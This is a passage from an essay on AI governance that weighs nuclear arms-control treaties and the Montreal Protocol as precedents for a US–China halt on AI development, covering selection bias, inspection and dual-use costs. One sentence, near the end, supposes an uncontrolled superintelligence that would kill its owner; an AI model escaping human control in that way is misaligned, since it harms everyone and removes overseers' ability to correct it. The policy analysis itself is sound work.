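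It is hard to measure whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works, because countries that never wanted the bomb readily joined it. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by comparing members with non-members that looked equally likely to join. They estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 6.65% for a non-member, almost six times as high. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but warns that governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the comparison may miss important differences between the two groups.

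American alliances clearly helped as well. Countries that trusted the United States to defend them had less need for a bomb, and the United States could threaten to withdraw that protection. But it also used the NPT. In the 1970s the United States and Canada pressed South Korea to ratify the treaty by threatening to withhold nuclear technology. South Korea ratified it in 1975 and soon abandoned its weapons programme. The treaty gave the allies a specific demand to make, and later gave inspectors the right to check compliance.

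Free Beacon is therefore right about the importance of American power, but probably wrong that the NPT added little. The NPT is a poor guide to whether the United States and China would stop AI development together, because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. It is more useful for predicting whether they could persuade other countries to stay out. They might do this by offering access to AI services or threatening to withhold chips, much as the treaty's founders did with nuclear technology. The INF and START treaties are closer precedents for an agreement between the two main rivals.

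### How far the comparison goes

Baker finds that the strongest system in each of three categories of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. But few countries are known to have tried to cheat under those systems, and some may have cheated without being caught. The effect of inspection is also hard to isolate, because there are few agreements to compare and they differed in much more than inspection.

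Countries also choose which treaties to sign. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) calls this selection bias a very real problem for anyone estimating what treaties achieve. For example, a 2002 agreement between the United States and Russia to reduce deployed nuclear warheads had no inspections of its own, but American intelligence expected Russia to comply anyway because keeping the weapons would have cost too much. An AI halt would require countries to give up something they want, so their compliance with agreements that are easy to keep is little evidence of whether they would comply with a halt.

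Because AI has civilian value, governments would give up more by promising to pause its development. Most technology has both civilian and military uses, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, and governments do not want to lose the civilian benefits of what they restrict. Nerve gas and long-range missiles had almost no civilian use, but a more capable AI model could be useful to nearly every business, and the same improvements could make it more dangerous.

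Scher compares AI with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion in 2025. A market's size and a company's value are not directly comparable, but the AI industry would clearly lose far more from a moratorium. Scher counters that an uncontrolled superintelligence, unlike a nuclear arsenal, would also kill its owner.

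Countries could simplify inspection by giving up some civilian uses as well as military ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers between the world wars could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made tanks easy to detect, but the economic loss might have been too great. Switching off every AI chip would also simplify inspection, but most proposed halts would let people keep using existing AI to avoid the economic loss.
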